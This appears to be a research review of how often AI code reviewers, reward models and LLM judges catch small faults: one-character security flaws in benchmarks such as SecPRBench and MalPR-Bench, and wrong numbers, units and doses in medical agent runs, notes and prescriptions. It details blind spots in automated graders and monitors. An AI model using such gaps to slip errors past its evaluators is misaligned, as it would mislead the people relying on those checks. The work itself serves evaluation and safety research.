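Each of the seven models gave both versions of the code the same answer in most pairs, so its verdicts depended mainly on the code that the versions share. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, at 0.67, but flagging every function gives the same score. When Cichoń and Dmitruk added 61 smaller open models, 37 of the 68 had a paired discrimination that wasn't clearly different from zero, much like the reward models that score near chance on security. The seven open models with extra security training had a paired discrimination between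 −0.03 and 0.04.

The functions contain usable clues. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity typically ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one in 78% of pairs of similar length. The written verdicts of the six models in a direct comparison scored only 50% to 57% on the full set of pairs. But the classifiers rely on code that patches tend to add, and they did little better than chance when a patch removed code.

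One published result conflicts with all of these. *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs right, whereas the best untuned model in the earlier studies that Cichoń and Dmitruk surveyed got about 22%. The figure is also hard to reconcile with *TREAT*'s own results on single functions, where the best model was right 69.5% of the time. A model that labels both functions correctly in 90.8% of pairs must label at least 90.8% of the functions correctly. Perhaps GPT-4.1 was given both versions side by side, which would make the task easier, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

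Some pairs may be impossible for a model or a person to judge from the function alone, because a function can be safe when its caller has already checked the input. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure how well people do on their pairs. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that without enough context, the paired test can't properly measure whether a model distinguishes patched code from vulnerable code. When models were very precise, few false alarms remained, and only a small fraction of those came from failing to notice the patch.

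### Flaws of a few characters

Flaws are harder to detect when the two versions of the code are more alike, at least for small models. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five models with about seven or eight billion parameters to detect vulnerabilities. They grouped the test pairs by CodeBLEU, a similarity measure that gives identical programs a score of 1. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% for guessing.

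| Similarity of the two versions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 53.8% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 57.4% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 57.8% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 60.7% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 64.1% |

The other four models showed a similar trend, but similarity explains little of their performance, with correlations below 0.1. Qwen3-8B showed no clear trend after training to reason before answering. Its accuracy was then between 52% and 56% at every level of similarity, so the lack of a trend isn't evidence that reasoning solved the problem.

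None of these studies reports results for single-character flaws, and there appears to be no published catch rate for them. The missing slash in the path check would be in the top similarity group, along with every other very small edit.

Flaws this small do occur in important software. In one attempted repair of the database program SQLite, a safety check allowed for a header of 30 bytes when the code needed 46. A malformed file could still make the program read past the end of its data, and the later fix corrected the number. This case is part of SecPRBench, a benchmark that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*

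### SecPRBench: 265 real changes

SecPRBench covers nine widely used projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL, curl and SQLite. In 258 of its 265 cases, a programmer's change accidentally introduced a security flaw that somebody later reported and fixed. The other seven changes, like the one in SQLite, were failed attempts to repair a flaw. Most earlier tests created a vulnerable change by undoing some or all of a later fix, which makes the flaw the main part of the diff. In SecPRBench the AI reviewer sees the original change, including any unrelated edits.

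Finding the change that introduced a flaw is difficult, because security notices usually identify only the fix. An AI agent traced each flaw back through the project's history. To check its answer, the team ran the same attack on three versions of the program wherever possible:

1. On the version before the change, the attack has to fail.
2. On the version with the change, it has to succeed.
3. On the version with the change and the later fix, it has to fail again.

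Automatic checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases. People decided the other 48, which include flaws that depend on timing and flaws that the usual memory-checking tool can't detect. Each case also has a repaired version that combines the original change with the later fix.

#### What counts as finding the flaw

The reviewer gets the diff, the programmer's message and the project's code, but no description of the flaw and no project history. It can search the code for up to an hour and report any number of findings. A finding counts only if the reviewer explains what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition the code violates.

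A reviewer that points to the right line earns credit only if it also describes the actual flaw. In Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, a changed function expected one kind of table number, but an unchanged caller still passed it another kind. The two numbers could refer to different tables. A general warning about missing bounds checks on that call would earn no credit, because it doesn't mention the mismatch.

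Claude Opus 5.5 judges the findings. It writes three to six conditions that separate the flaw from similar bugs, looks for a finding that meets them, and then checks that the flaw is present in the code. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with it on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. The researchers examined 25 of the disagreements and sided with Opus in 21. Opus 5.5 is also one of the reviewers being tested, but replacing it as judge changed only seven of the 265 verdicts on its own reviews.

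#### Results

| Reviewer | All flaws (265) | Memory errors (125) | Logic errors (86) | Average cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% | $0.74 |
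| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four are too small to rank them. Their lead over the others comes mostly from the harder flaws. On flaws that only one to three of the other models found, each of the top four found about half, while MiniMax M3 found 5% and the other three found 10% to 19%. Newer models sometimes close that gap. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. GPT-6 Luna did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it cost far less to run.

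A programmer who reads only the first comment would see fewer of these flaws. Grok found 78% of them somewhere in its reports, but its first finding was the right one in between 46% and 56% of its reviews.

On average, the eight models caught 73.1% of memory errors and 51.5% of logic errors. Memory errors include reading past the end of a buffer and using memory that the program has already released. Logic errors are mistakes in what the code decides or does. About a third of the logic errors come from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which is the hardest project in the set. Outside V8, every model's catch rate was still lower for logic errors than for memory errors, by 4 to 22 percentage points.

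There were 23 flaws that none of the eight models found, and 13 of them were logic errors. If the models' misses were independent, all eight would have missed fewer than one flaw. The gains from adding reviewers therefore shrink quickly. Grok, GPT-6 Sol and GLM together found 238 flaws, and all eight models found 242. The 23 missed flaws may have been unusually hard to find, but the judge may also have been too strict about some of them.

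### The right file and the wrong flaw

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. In 22% it reported nothing, and in 9% it commented only on other files. Reviewers almost always opened the right file, but the diff nearly always included it.

A nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, shows how close a wrong diagnosis can be to the right one. The change was in the code for SMB, a protocol for sharing files over a network. After it, a request no longer had its own copy of a file path, only a pointer into memory that belonged to the connection. When curl closed the connection and released that memory, the pointer still held the old address. If the request then used the path, it would read memory that curl might already have reused. Programmers call this a use-after-free error.

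All eight models commented on this file. Four reported a memory leak, meaning the program never releases the memory. The three GPT models reported a logic bug. GLM 5.3 came closest. It correctly identified that the path pointed into the connection's memory, but classified this as a leak and a possible future hazard. One judge accepted that answer, but the other, Opus, rejected it, and the researchers agreed with Opus.

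A leak and a use-after-free error need different repairs. A programmer who believed the leak report would add code to release the memory but leave the pointer to released memory in place. A test that gave credit for naming the right file, or just for calling the change unsafe, would have counted these reviews as successes.

Flaws were also harder to diagnose when the cause involved several files. The average catch rate was 69.6% when the cause lay in one file and 38.5% when it involved five or more. The gap remained among diffs of similar size, so the size of the change doesn't fully explain it.

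### Repaired changes and false alarms

The repaired companions don't give a false alarm rate, although they resemble the correct versions in a paired test. A finding counts as a detection only if the flaw is present, and the companions don't contain the flaw. A reviewer that wrongly reports the repaired flaw therefore gets the same verdict as one that notices the repair. No companion received a positive verdict, which the scoring rule made nearly certain.

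The number of findings gives some indirect evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.6 findings on the vulnerable changes and 2.2 on the repaired ones. When a model's only finding on a vulnerable change was correct, it reported nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time, compared with 16% when that finding was wrong. Models that diagnosed the flaw correctly therefore often seem to have noticed the repair.

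The reviewers still commented on most of the repaired changes. If any comment on the right file counted as a detection, they would have been credited with finding the removed flaw in 75% of these changes. Some of the comments may describe other real bugs, since nobody checked the rest of the code. SecPRBench can't show how many of an AI reviewer's warnings are real, or how often the reviewer would flag an ordinary change.

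### Security-focused review tools

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tools that guide a model through a security review. Yang and colleagues compared each tool with the same model working in an ordinary coding program. The Anthropic comparison covers the 260 changes that Anthropic's tool finished.

| Setup | Catch rate | Findings per change | Cost per change | Minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
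| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Security | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.8% | 2.5 | $0.35 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Defending Code | 81.5% | 8.4 | $3.65 | 7.6 |

Costs and times are averages for the OpenAI pair and medians for the Anthropic pair, so they are comparable only within each pair.

OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the catch rate by 8.3 points while costing five times as much. The rate fell mainly because Codex Security reported nothing on 72 changes, compared with 41 for the model alone. That caution could be worthwhile in everyday use, where few changes contain a security flaw and false alarms waste time. But this test contained only vulnerable changes, so it could measure the drawback of caution but not the benefit.

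Anthropic's Defending Code raised the catch rate by 7.7 points at about ten times the cost. It found all ten concurrency flaws, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, while no model working alone found more than six. It also found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed. But programmers would have far more to read, because the tool made about 1,500 more comments across the 260 changes, or roughly 77 for each of the 20 additional known flaws it found. Its reports on the six previously missed flaws each contained 14 to 32 findings.

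The tools differ in their prompts and in how much computing they use, so these results don't show which feature helped or hurt.

### Rejecting a change without naming its flaw

Many AI reviewers also decide whether to merge a change. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a reviewer blocks a vulnerable change without naming the flaw that makes it vulnerable. Its benchmark, MalPR-Bench, contains 89 vulnerable pull requests and 50 versions with a complete fix. It scores reviewers separately on blocking the change, naming the flaw and citing the code that proves it.

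In one case, a new feature let users resume a task by sending its ID number. The code never checked that the task belonged to the user's project, so a user with the right number could open another project's data. The commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how secrets appeared on the user's screen. Fixing that problem would still have left the other project's data exposed.

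The researchers compared CodeRabbit with PRGuard, their own system, on 31 vulnerable changes. PRGuard, which used a DeepSeek model in this comparison, proposes possible flaws and then checks each one against the project's code. The table groups the same 31 cases by type of flaw and again by where they came from.

| Cases | Number | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw |
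|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code is present | 17 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| A necessary check is missing | 14 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| From project histories | 19 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Discovered by PRGuard | 12 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

CodeRabbit blocked nine of the 14 changes with a missing check but named the flaw in only three. PRGuard's advantage is less convincing in light of the last two rows, because its whole lead comes from 12 flaws it had discovered in an earlier run with another model. On the other 19, the two systems named the same number of flaws. CodeRabbit's gap between changes blocked and flaws named was also only two cases there, so the size of that gap depends heavily on which flaws are in the test.

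PRGuard also struggled when a larger security fix left out one necessary check, naming only three of seven such flaws. It named all 37 flaws that the researchers had created by deleting an existing check, where the diff shows the deletion. Seven is a small sample, but the difference fits CodeRabbit's results, because an omitted check leaves no line in the diff for a reviewer to object to.

Reviewers sometimes have to look outside the changed files to see that a check is missing. CodeRabbit named none of the seven flaws that needed such evidence, compared with 16 of the other 24. Access to the whole project wasn't enough. Chen and colleagues let an OpenAI Codex agent search freely in three cases that required a comparison with similar code elsewhere. It blocked the change in four of six runs but never named the flaw.

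A reviewer can also identify a flaw without blocking the change. With GPT-5.5, PRGuard named the flaw in 54 of 63 vulnerable changes but blocked only 43. Counting only rejections would therefore understate how many flaws it found.

This benchmark, unlike SecPRBench, measures how often a reviewer wrongly blocks a repaired change. PRGuard blocked five of the 50 fully repaired changes (10%) with GPT-5.5 and four (8%) with DeepSeek. CodeRabbit blocked none, but it reviewed only six, too few to estimate its rate.

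### Unsafe defaults

Unsafe defaults include disabled certificate checks, predictable "random" numbers and overly permissive access settings. No study described here separately measures how often AI reviewers catch such errors. SecPRBench covers systems software, and nearly half of its flaws are memory errors. Cichoń and Dmitruk used only pairs of C or C++ functions, so their results provide little evidence about whether AI reviewers catch unsafe settings in a typical web application.

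MalPR-Bench includes a few relevant cases. One payment program sent files over SFTP, an encrypted transfer method, without checking the server's host key to confirm that it had reached the right server and not an impostor. Other cases involve weak randomness in Dify, a platform for building AI applications, and an administrator default in APISIX, which manages web traffic. Chen and colleagues don't report results for these cases as a group.

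An unsafe default can be obvious in a diff or not appear in it at all. A text search finds `verify=False`, but it can't find a host key check that the programmer forgot to write. The benchmark classifies the SFTP flaw as a missing check, a type that CodeRabbit named in only three of 14 cases.

*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of models that write code, reports that changing one character in a prompt can turn the resulting code from secure to vulnerable. The researchers tried to predict from a model's internal state, before it began writing, whether the code would be secure. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions averaged 0.75 for flaws in handling input and 0.67 for unsafe defaults that a single value or keyword would fix. The researchers suggest that models choose these defaults only while writing. If so, the same model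 may choose a safe setting in one answer and an unsafe one in the next, and a reviewer would have to check the setting every time.

### Searching for flaws and grading an answer

AI systems can find serious, previously unknown flaws when they have time to search and people to check the results. Chen and colleagues began with about 890 changes from project histories. A language model selected about 80 that seemed worth investigating, and PRGuard blocked 19 of them. Further checks confirmed 14 flaws in the source code, and the team produced working attacks for 12. One of these flaws let anyone who registered on a website read other users' password-reset messages and take over the site.

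This is strong evidence that the system can find dangerous flaws, but it doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many flaws remained among the other changes. The project could also discard weak results at each stage, and seven of the 19 blocked changes were never confirmed with a working attack. A grader that has to pass or fail every answer can't skip the difficult ones, and both wrong passes and wrong fails count as mistakes.

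A search can also succeed by finding any flaw. Google's Big Sleep project gave an AI system a recent change to SQLite as a starting point, and the system found a vulnerability only loosely related to that change. The discovery was useful because the flaw hadn't yet reached a released version. In SecPRBench, the same finding would count as a miss, because the reviewer must explain the particular flaw the change introduced.

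The reviewers in SecPRBench could read the whole project and follow a value from one file to another, but reward models and many LLM judges get only the task and the answer. For a grader that gets a single function, the low scores on paired functions are a better guide than Grok's 78%, although the models in those paired tests were also older.

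## Do AI judges notice wrong numbers, units and doses?

LLM judges catch nearly all tenfold dose errors and unit swaps when they can see the whole medical record. But they catch only about half of the cases where an agent misreports a value from that record. In ordinary text, older judges often missed a wrong date or figure unless they had a reference answer. Some judges that catch almost every error in a medical text also reject a large share of correct texts.

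### Altered numbers in ordinary answers

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested the AI judges of the time on small errors. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then rewrote its answers to include particular errors, and graduate students checked the altered versions. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain an error from one of 22 categories, and the other 516 contain only harmless changes, such as a paraphrase.

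GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge. It scored the original and the altered answer separately, and an error counted as missed if the score didn't fall. It missed 58% of the errors when it gave only a score, 48% when it also had to explain its score, and 21% when it had the original answer as a reference.

Six of the categories involve numbers, units or formulas. The last three columns show the percentage of errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed.

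| Error | Cases | Score only | Score and explanation | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number in a factual answer, such as 1887 for 1987 | 74 | 70 | 59 | 8 |
| Calculation error, such as 2 + 3 = 6 | 149 | 19 | 23 | 4 |
| Number miscopied from the question | 83 | 17 | 14 | 5 |
| Wrong final result after correct working | 97 | 44 | 44 | 1 |
| Wrong unit | 77 | 14 | 21 | 13 |
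| Wrong formula, such as 2πr for πr² | 88 | 17 | 22 | 1 |

A judge can check a calculation by redoing it, but it has to know the date of an event to notice that the year is wrong. That probably explains why GPT-4-Turbo missed far more wrong numbers in factual answers than calculation errors. It doesn't explain why GPT-4-Turbo also missed 44% of wrong final results, since in those answers the number reported at the end contradicts the correct working before it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did even worse than GPT-4-Turbo on factual numbers, missing 85% and 89% of the errors when given the same request for a score and an explanation.

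The reference answer helped less than the last column suggests, because that column uses a test that is more lenient on the judge. With a reference, an error counted as missed only if the judge gave the altered answer a perfect 10. GPT-4-Turbo gave a 10 to six of the 74 answers with a wrong number and a 9 to another 21, so 36% of these answers lost at most one point.

The harmless changes show how much of a catch rate comes from general strictness. With a reference, Llama 3 70B gave a perfect score to at most 5% of the faulty answers in each broad group, but also to only 13% of the harmless rewrites. Its high catch rate therefore partly reflects how rarely it gave any answer full marks.

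A detailed grading guide seems to have made GPT-4-Turbo more lenient but also more accurate in tests by Doddapaneni and colleagues. The model caught fewer errors with the guide than with a simple prompt. In the reasoning tasks, which contain most of the number errors, it caught 67% with the guide and 75% with the simple prompt. However, its scores also changed for only 4% of harmless rewrites with the guide, compared with 29% with the simple prompt. The gap between the two rates was therefore 63 points with the guide and 46 points without it. This comparison is rough because the harmless rewrites also cover other kinds of task.

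### Errors that the explanation mentions but the score ignores

A judge can notice an error and still give full marks. Doddapaneni and colleagues took the 904 errors that GPT-4-Turbo had missed when it gave both a score and an explanation, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether each explanation reported any mistake. GPT-3.5-Turbo found that 140 of the explanations, or 15%, did.

The share was much higher in reasoning tasks, at 47 of 124, and for calculation errors alone it was 15 of 34. For wrong numbers in factual answers it was only three of 44, so GPT-4-Turbo rarely mentioned those errors. These counts may be slightly too high, because GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake, and some explanations may have described one other than the actual error.

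### Inserted faults in the work of medical agents

GPT-4-Turbo is long out of date, and its test covered general knowledge and school mathematics. A November 2026 study by Ghafouri tested newer judges on errors that could harm a patient. It used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which AI agents look up results and place orders for 100 anonymised patients. Only three of its 300 tasks require a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 tasks in which a patient needs potassium or magnesium.

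Two open-weight agents attempted every task twice, producing 1,260 runs. Ghafouri kept a run as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. The checker confirms, for example, that the agent opened the right patient's record, looked up the necessary lab result and reported values that match the record. Where no suitable run existed, Ghafouri scripted a correct one from the benchmark's solutions. This gave 193 correct runs, 137 from agents and 56 scripted.

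Each of the 416 faulty copies contains one inserted error. Another 60 copies contain a harmless edit, such as a trailing zero after a number. Six open-weight judges with 8 to 120 billion parameters evaluated each run on its own. The table gives the percentage of errors the judges caught when they saw the full record of the run.

| Inserted error | Copies | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker | Benchmark's grader |
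|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit swap | 60 | 99 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Decision that contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 78 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
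| Misreported value | 60 | 49 | 35 | 70 | 100 |
| All errors | 416 | 84 | 87 | 71 | 91 |

The judges caught 95% of skipped laboratory checks, but they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct runs from which those faulty copies were made, compared with only 6% of correct runs overall. This follows from Ghafouri's figure for paired discrimination, the catch rate minus the flag rate on the matching correct runs, which is 0.74 or less for this kind of error.

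#### What the judge can see

The judges' performance depended mostly on how much of the run they saw. All of these results come from judges prompted to examine each step.

| Information given to the judge | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged by the error | Paired discrimination, final answer changed by the error | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
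| Also the agent's queries and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

As in Mohammadi's support-desk test, a judge that sees only the agent's answer can't catch an error that leaves that answer unchanged. For example, if someone multiplies the potassium dose in an order by ten, the agent's report that it has placed the order stays the same. In Ghafouri's study, every dose error, unit swap and wrong code left the answer unchanged.

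Judges that saw only the agent's answer were no better at catching errors that changed the answer. If an agent reports a potassium level of 3.9 when the record shows 3.1, both numbers are plausible, and the judge has no record to check against. Showing the judges the record system's responses raised paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.64.

Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered paired discrimination by 0.18. The reasoning sometimes repeats the wrong value, which may make that value seem better supported. Changing the instructions had a smaller effect. With the same information, switching between a general question, a step-by-step review and a clinical safety checklist changed paired discrimination by no more than 0.10.

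#### Misreported values

Even with the full record, the average judge caught only 49% of misreported values. A majority vote lowered this to 35%, because it removes correct warnings whenever most of the judges miss an error. By Ghafouri's rules, 18 of the errors the majority missed, all of them misreported values, could cause a patient at least temporary harm that needs treatment.

Some judges mentioned the discrepancy but passed the run anyway. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine whose explanations acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. Similarly, GPT-4-Turbo described a calculation error without lowering the score.

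#### Tenfold doses and the medical model

MedGemma 27B, a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B with extra medical training, failed to flag four of the nine doses that were ten times too high. None of the other five judges missed any. MedGemma's paired discrimination over all the errors was also lower than the general model's (0.73 compared with 0.81). Medical training therefore doesn't guarantee a safer judge, though nine overdoses are too few to measure how much worse MedGemma is. Ghafouri counts 12 errors in the most dangerous class, and the confidence interval for the share that MedGemma missed runs from 8% to 67%.

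The 93% catch rate for doses means about eight misses in 108 verdicts. Four were overdoses that MedGemma missed, so the rest must have been doses ten times too low.

This evidence is encouraging but narrow. All 18 dose errors involve potassium or magnesium and change the dose by a factor of ten. Of the 34 correct runs with medication orders, 32 came from scripts, so the judges saw few orders that an agent had written. The results don't show whether the same judges would notice a doubled dose or a child's dose based on the wrong weight.

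#### Judges combined with fixed rules

The benchmark's grader, which has reference answers, caught 91% of the inserted errors but accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. The rule-based checker, which works without reference answers, caught every skipped check. It missed 70% of unit swaps and all the wrong codes, which the judges caught easily. Together, the checker and the judges caught 97% of errors, counting an error as caught if either the checker or a majority of judges flagged it.

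Adding the checker couldn't raise the false alarm rate in this test, because a run counted as correct only if it had already passed the checker. Ghafouri also chose the rules and the kinds of error to insert. A hospital that wrote its own rules would meet mistakes nobody had planned for, so its combined catch rate would probably be lower. Adding more judges helped much less than adding the checker, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. All six together reached a paired discrimination of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge.

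The checker also flagged nine of the 587 unaltered agent runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In each of the nine, the agent correctly placed no order but hadn't looked up the laboratory result that would justify that decision.

### Wrong doses in written medical advice

Medical advice from a chatbot is free text, unlike an agent's order, which has separate fields for the drug, dose and unit. Developers usually grade this advice with an LLM judge and a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges in medicine. Where researchers measured the judges' agreement with human experts, it was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks. Agreement on overall quality doesn't show whether a judge would notice one wrong dose.

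In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors into medical answers to test whether AI judges would notice them. In one example, a judge using the same rubric gave indistinguishable scores to a safe instruction and a version whose dose was a hundred times too high.

In the main experiment, OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks, and a Gemini model added one error to each answer. The 13 kinds of error include wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. Automatic checks confirmed that the rest of each answer stayed much the same. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

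The original and the faulty answer often received the same score under the rubrics. The rubrics worked best when a criterion covered the affected fact, and worse when the rubric's author hadn't anticipated the error. For example, if a criterion requires only that the answer recommend paracetamol, an answer that recommends a dose of 2,000 mg still gets full credit.

Another experiment in the study supports this explanation. Judges scored 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. With very specific rubrics, they reached 0.79 on the hardest pairs (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that check particular facts, their result fell to 0.66 and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

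Adding rubric criteria for known errors improved detection, but this requires knowing in advance which errors to expect. The new criteria also flagged some of the original answers. Some developers use rubric scores as training rewards, so the errors that rubrics miss can affect what a model learns.

### Missing medical information

A text can be dangerous because it leaves out a dose or an allergy. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. In an audit of three commercial scribes, the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

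The researchers built pairs of notes that differ in a single error. The faulty note omits a fact from the consultation in 293 pairs and contains an added or altered one in 202. The judge reads the transcript and the note. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered information, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing information. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so these figures aren't comparable with Ghafouri's. When the judges saw one note at a time, no design flagged notes with missing facts reliably more often than complete ones.

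People don't seem to share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught missing information about as often as other objective errors.

GPT-4-Turbo had the same difficulty in the 2024 checklist study. When it gave only a score, it missed 65 of the 69 answers that had lost an important fact. It still gave 36 of them a perfect score when it had the complete original as a reference.

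The 95% catch rate for skipped laboratory checks comes from a very different task, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with these results. An order for potassium makes it obvious which laboratory result the agent needed. A consultation contains around 25 to 33 core facts, and any of them could be missing from the note. The judges in Ghafouri's study also flagged many correct runs as suspicious.

Reference notes don't easily solve this problem. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations. Every note contained at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections of notes averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. A judge that treated such a note as the correct answer would penalise some accurate notes and accept some faulty ones.

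### Medical texts with one error

Other benchmarks test whether a model can find a single mistake in a short account of a patient's case. The largest, *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025), contains 3,848 texts from medical exam questions and hospital notes. Each text is either correct or contains one error in the diagnosis, the next step, the treatment, the drug or the organism causing the disease. There is no separate category for wrong doses.

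OpenAI's o1-preview flagged 93% to 100% of the errors in each category, more than either of the two doctors who did the same task. But its overall accuracy was only 67%, compared with 80% and 72% for the doctors, who judged about three fifths of the texts. The published figures imply that o1-preview caught 95% of the errors but also flagged 62% of the correct texts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 63% of the errors and flagged 22% of the correct texts. Claude was therefore better at telling faulty texts from correct ones, although it missed far more errors. Of the 57 texts with a wrong drug, o1-preview flagged 55 and Claude flagged 40.

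*MEDRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) introduces a similar test with 663 Japanese texts and 458 English texts, the latter taken from MEDEC. Models must identify the sentence that contains the error. On the English texts, GPT-5 identified 96% of the faulty sentences, but its F1 of 0.82 implies that it also flagged between 44% and 50% of the correct texts. A model that flagged every text would get an F1 of 0.69.

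This benchmark's dose category contains only eight Japanese texts and three English ones, so both its good and bad results are weak evidence. One medical model found none of the dose errors in Japanese. Another model's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 12.5% after training on this kind of task, a difference of four texts. GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 each found all 11 errors, but even a perfect result on 11 texts is compatible with a true catch rate of about 72%.

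### Checking prescriptions

Prescription studies include many more dose errors. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tested five chatbots on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. Experts had identified 270 problems in the prescriptions, 94 of them about the dose or how to take the drug. A chatbot got credit only if it named the problem and gave the right reason.

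| Chatbot | Dose and usage problems caught | All problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 79% | 65% |
| Kimi | 74% | 70% |
| Qwen | 64% | 57% |
| Doubao | 60% | 52% |
| ChatGPT | 45% | 45% |

The ranking is weak evidence about the companies' best models, because the team used the chatbots' public websites in April 2026, and the ChatGPT version was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Current leading models probably do better. The answer key lists only real problems, so Huang and colleagues didn't include false alarms in their results.

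False alarms were common in a smaller study that did count them. For *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 pediatric cases, 30 correct and 30 with one medication error each. The errors were 12 wrong doses, eight wrong frequencies and ten wrong drugs. In English, GPT-5 identified 27 of the 30 errors but reported an error in eight of the 30 correct cases. Microsoft Copilot identified 29 errors and wrongly flagged seven correct cases, while GPT-4o identified 22 and wrongly flagged six. The results don't separate dose errors from the others.

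At the same rates, only about 15% of GPT-5's warnings would point to real errors in a pharmacy where 5% of prescriptions were wrong. Its results also depended on the language. In Arabic, it identified 25 of the 30 errors and wrongly flagged ten correct cases.

A pharmacist could in principle filter out the false alarms. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six pharmacists and 91 prescribing errors in 40 complex hospital cases. Only about a third of the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported on its own were real. Working alone, it caught 52% of the errors that could cause serious harm, and pharmacists who used it caught 66%. Over all errors, pharmacists found 61% with the model's help and 46% without it, but the differences between Claude alone, pharmacists alone and the two together weren't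 statistically significant.

Doses were the exception to this improvement, as the pharmacists identified 52% of the problems with dose, frequency or duration working alone but 43% with the model's help. Ong and colleagues note that dosing practice varies between regions and hospitals, and that the model had no special training on current dosing guidelines. They compare the result to an earlier finding that inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. With so few pharmacists, the drop could be chance, but it shows why we can't simply add a judge's catch rate on doses to a person's.

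## Why do AI graders miss small errors?

AI graders miss small errors for several reasons. Reward models learn from people who often missed the errors too, and from pairs of answers that differ in many ways that are easier to see. When judges that reason before answering miss an error, it is more often because they lack the evidence, misread what they find or share the writer's mistakes. Another hypothesis is that neural networks struggle to learn scores that change sharply after a tiny edit, but several results count against it.

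### Raters who overlook the error

Suppose two answers differ only in a small error, and raters prefer the correct one with probability p. If d is the correct answer's score minus the faulty one's, the average pairwise loss over many such ratings is

loss(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The first term comes from raters who chose the correct answer and the second from those who chose the faulty one. The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives

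d = log(p / (1 − p))

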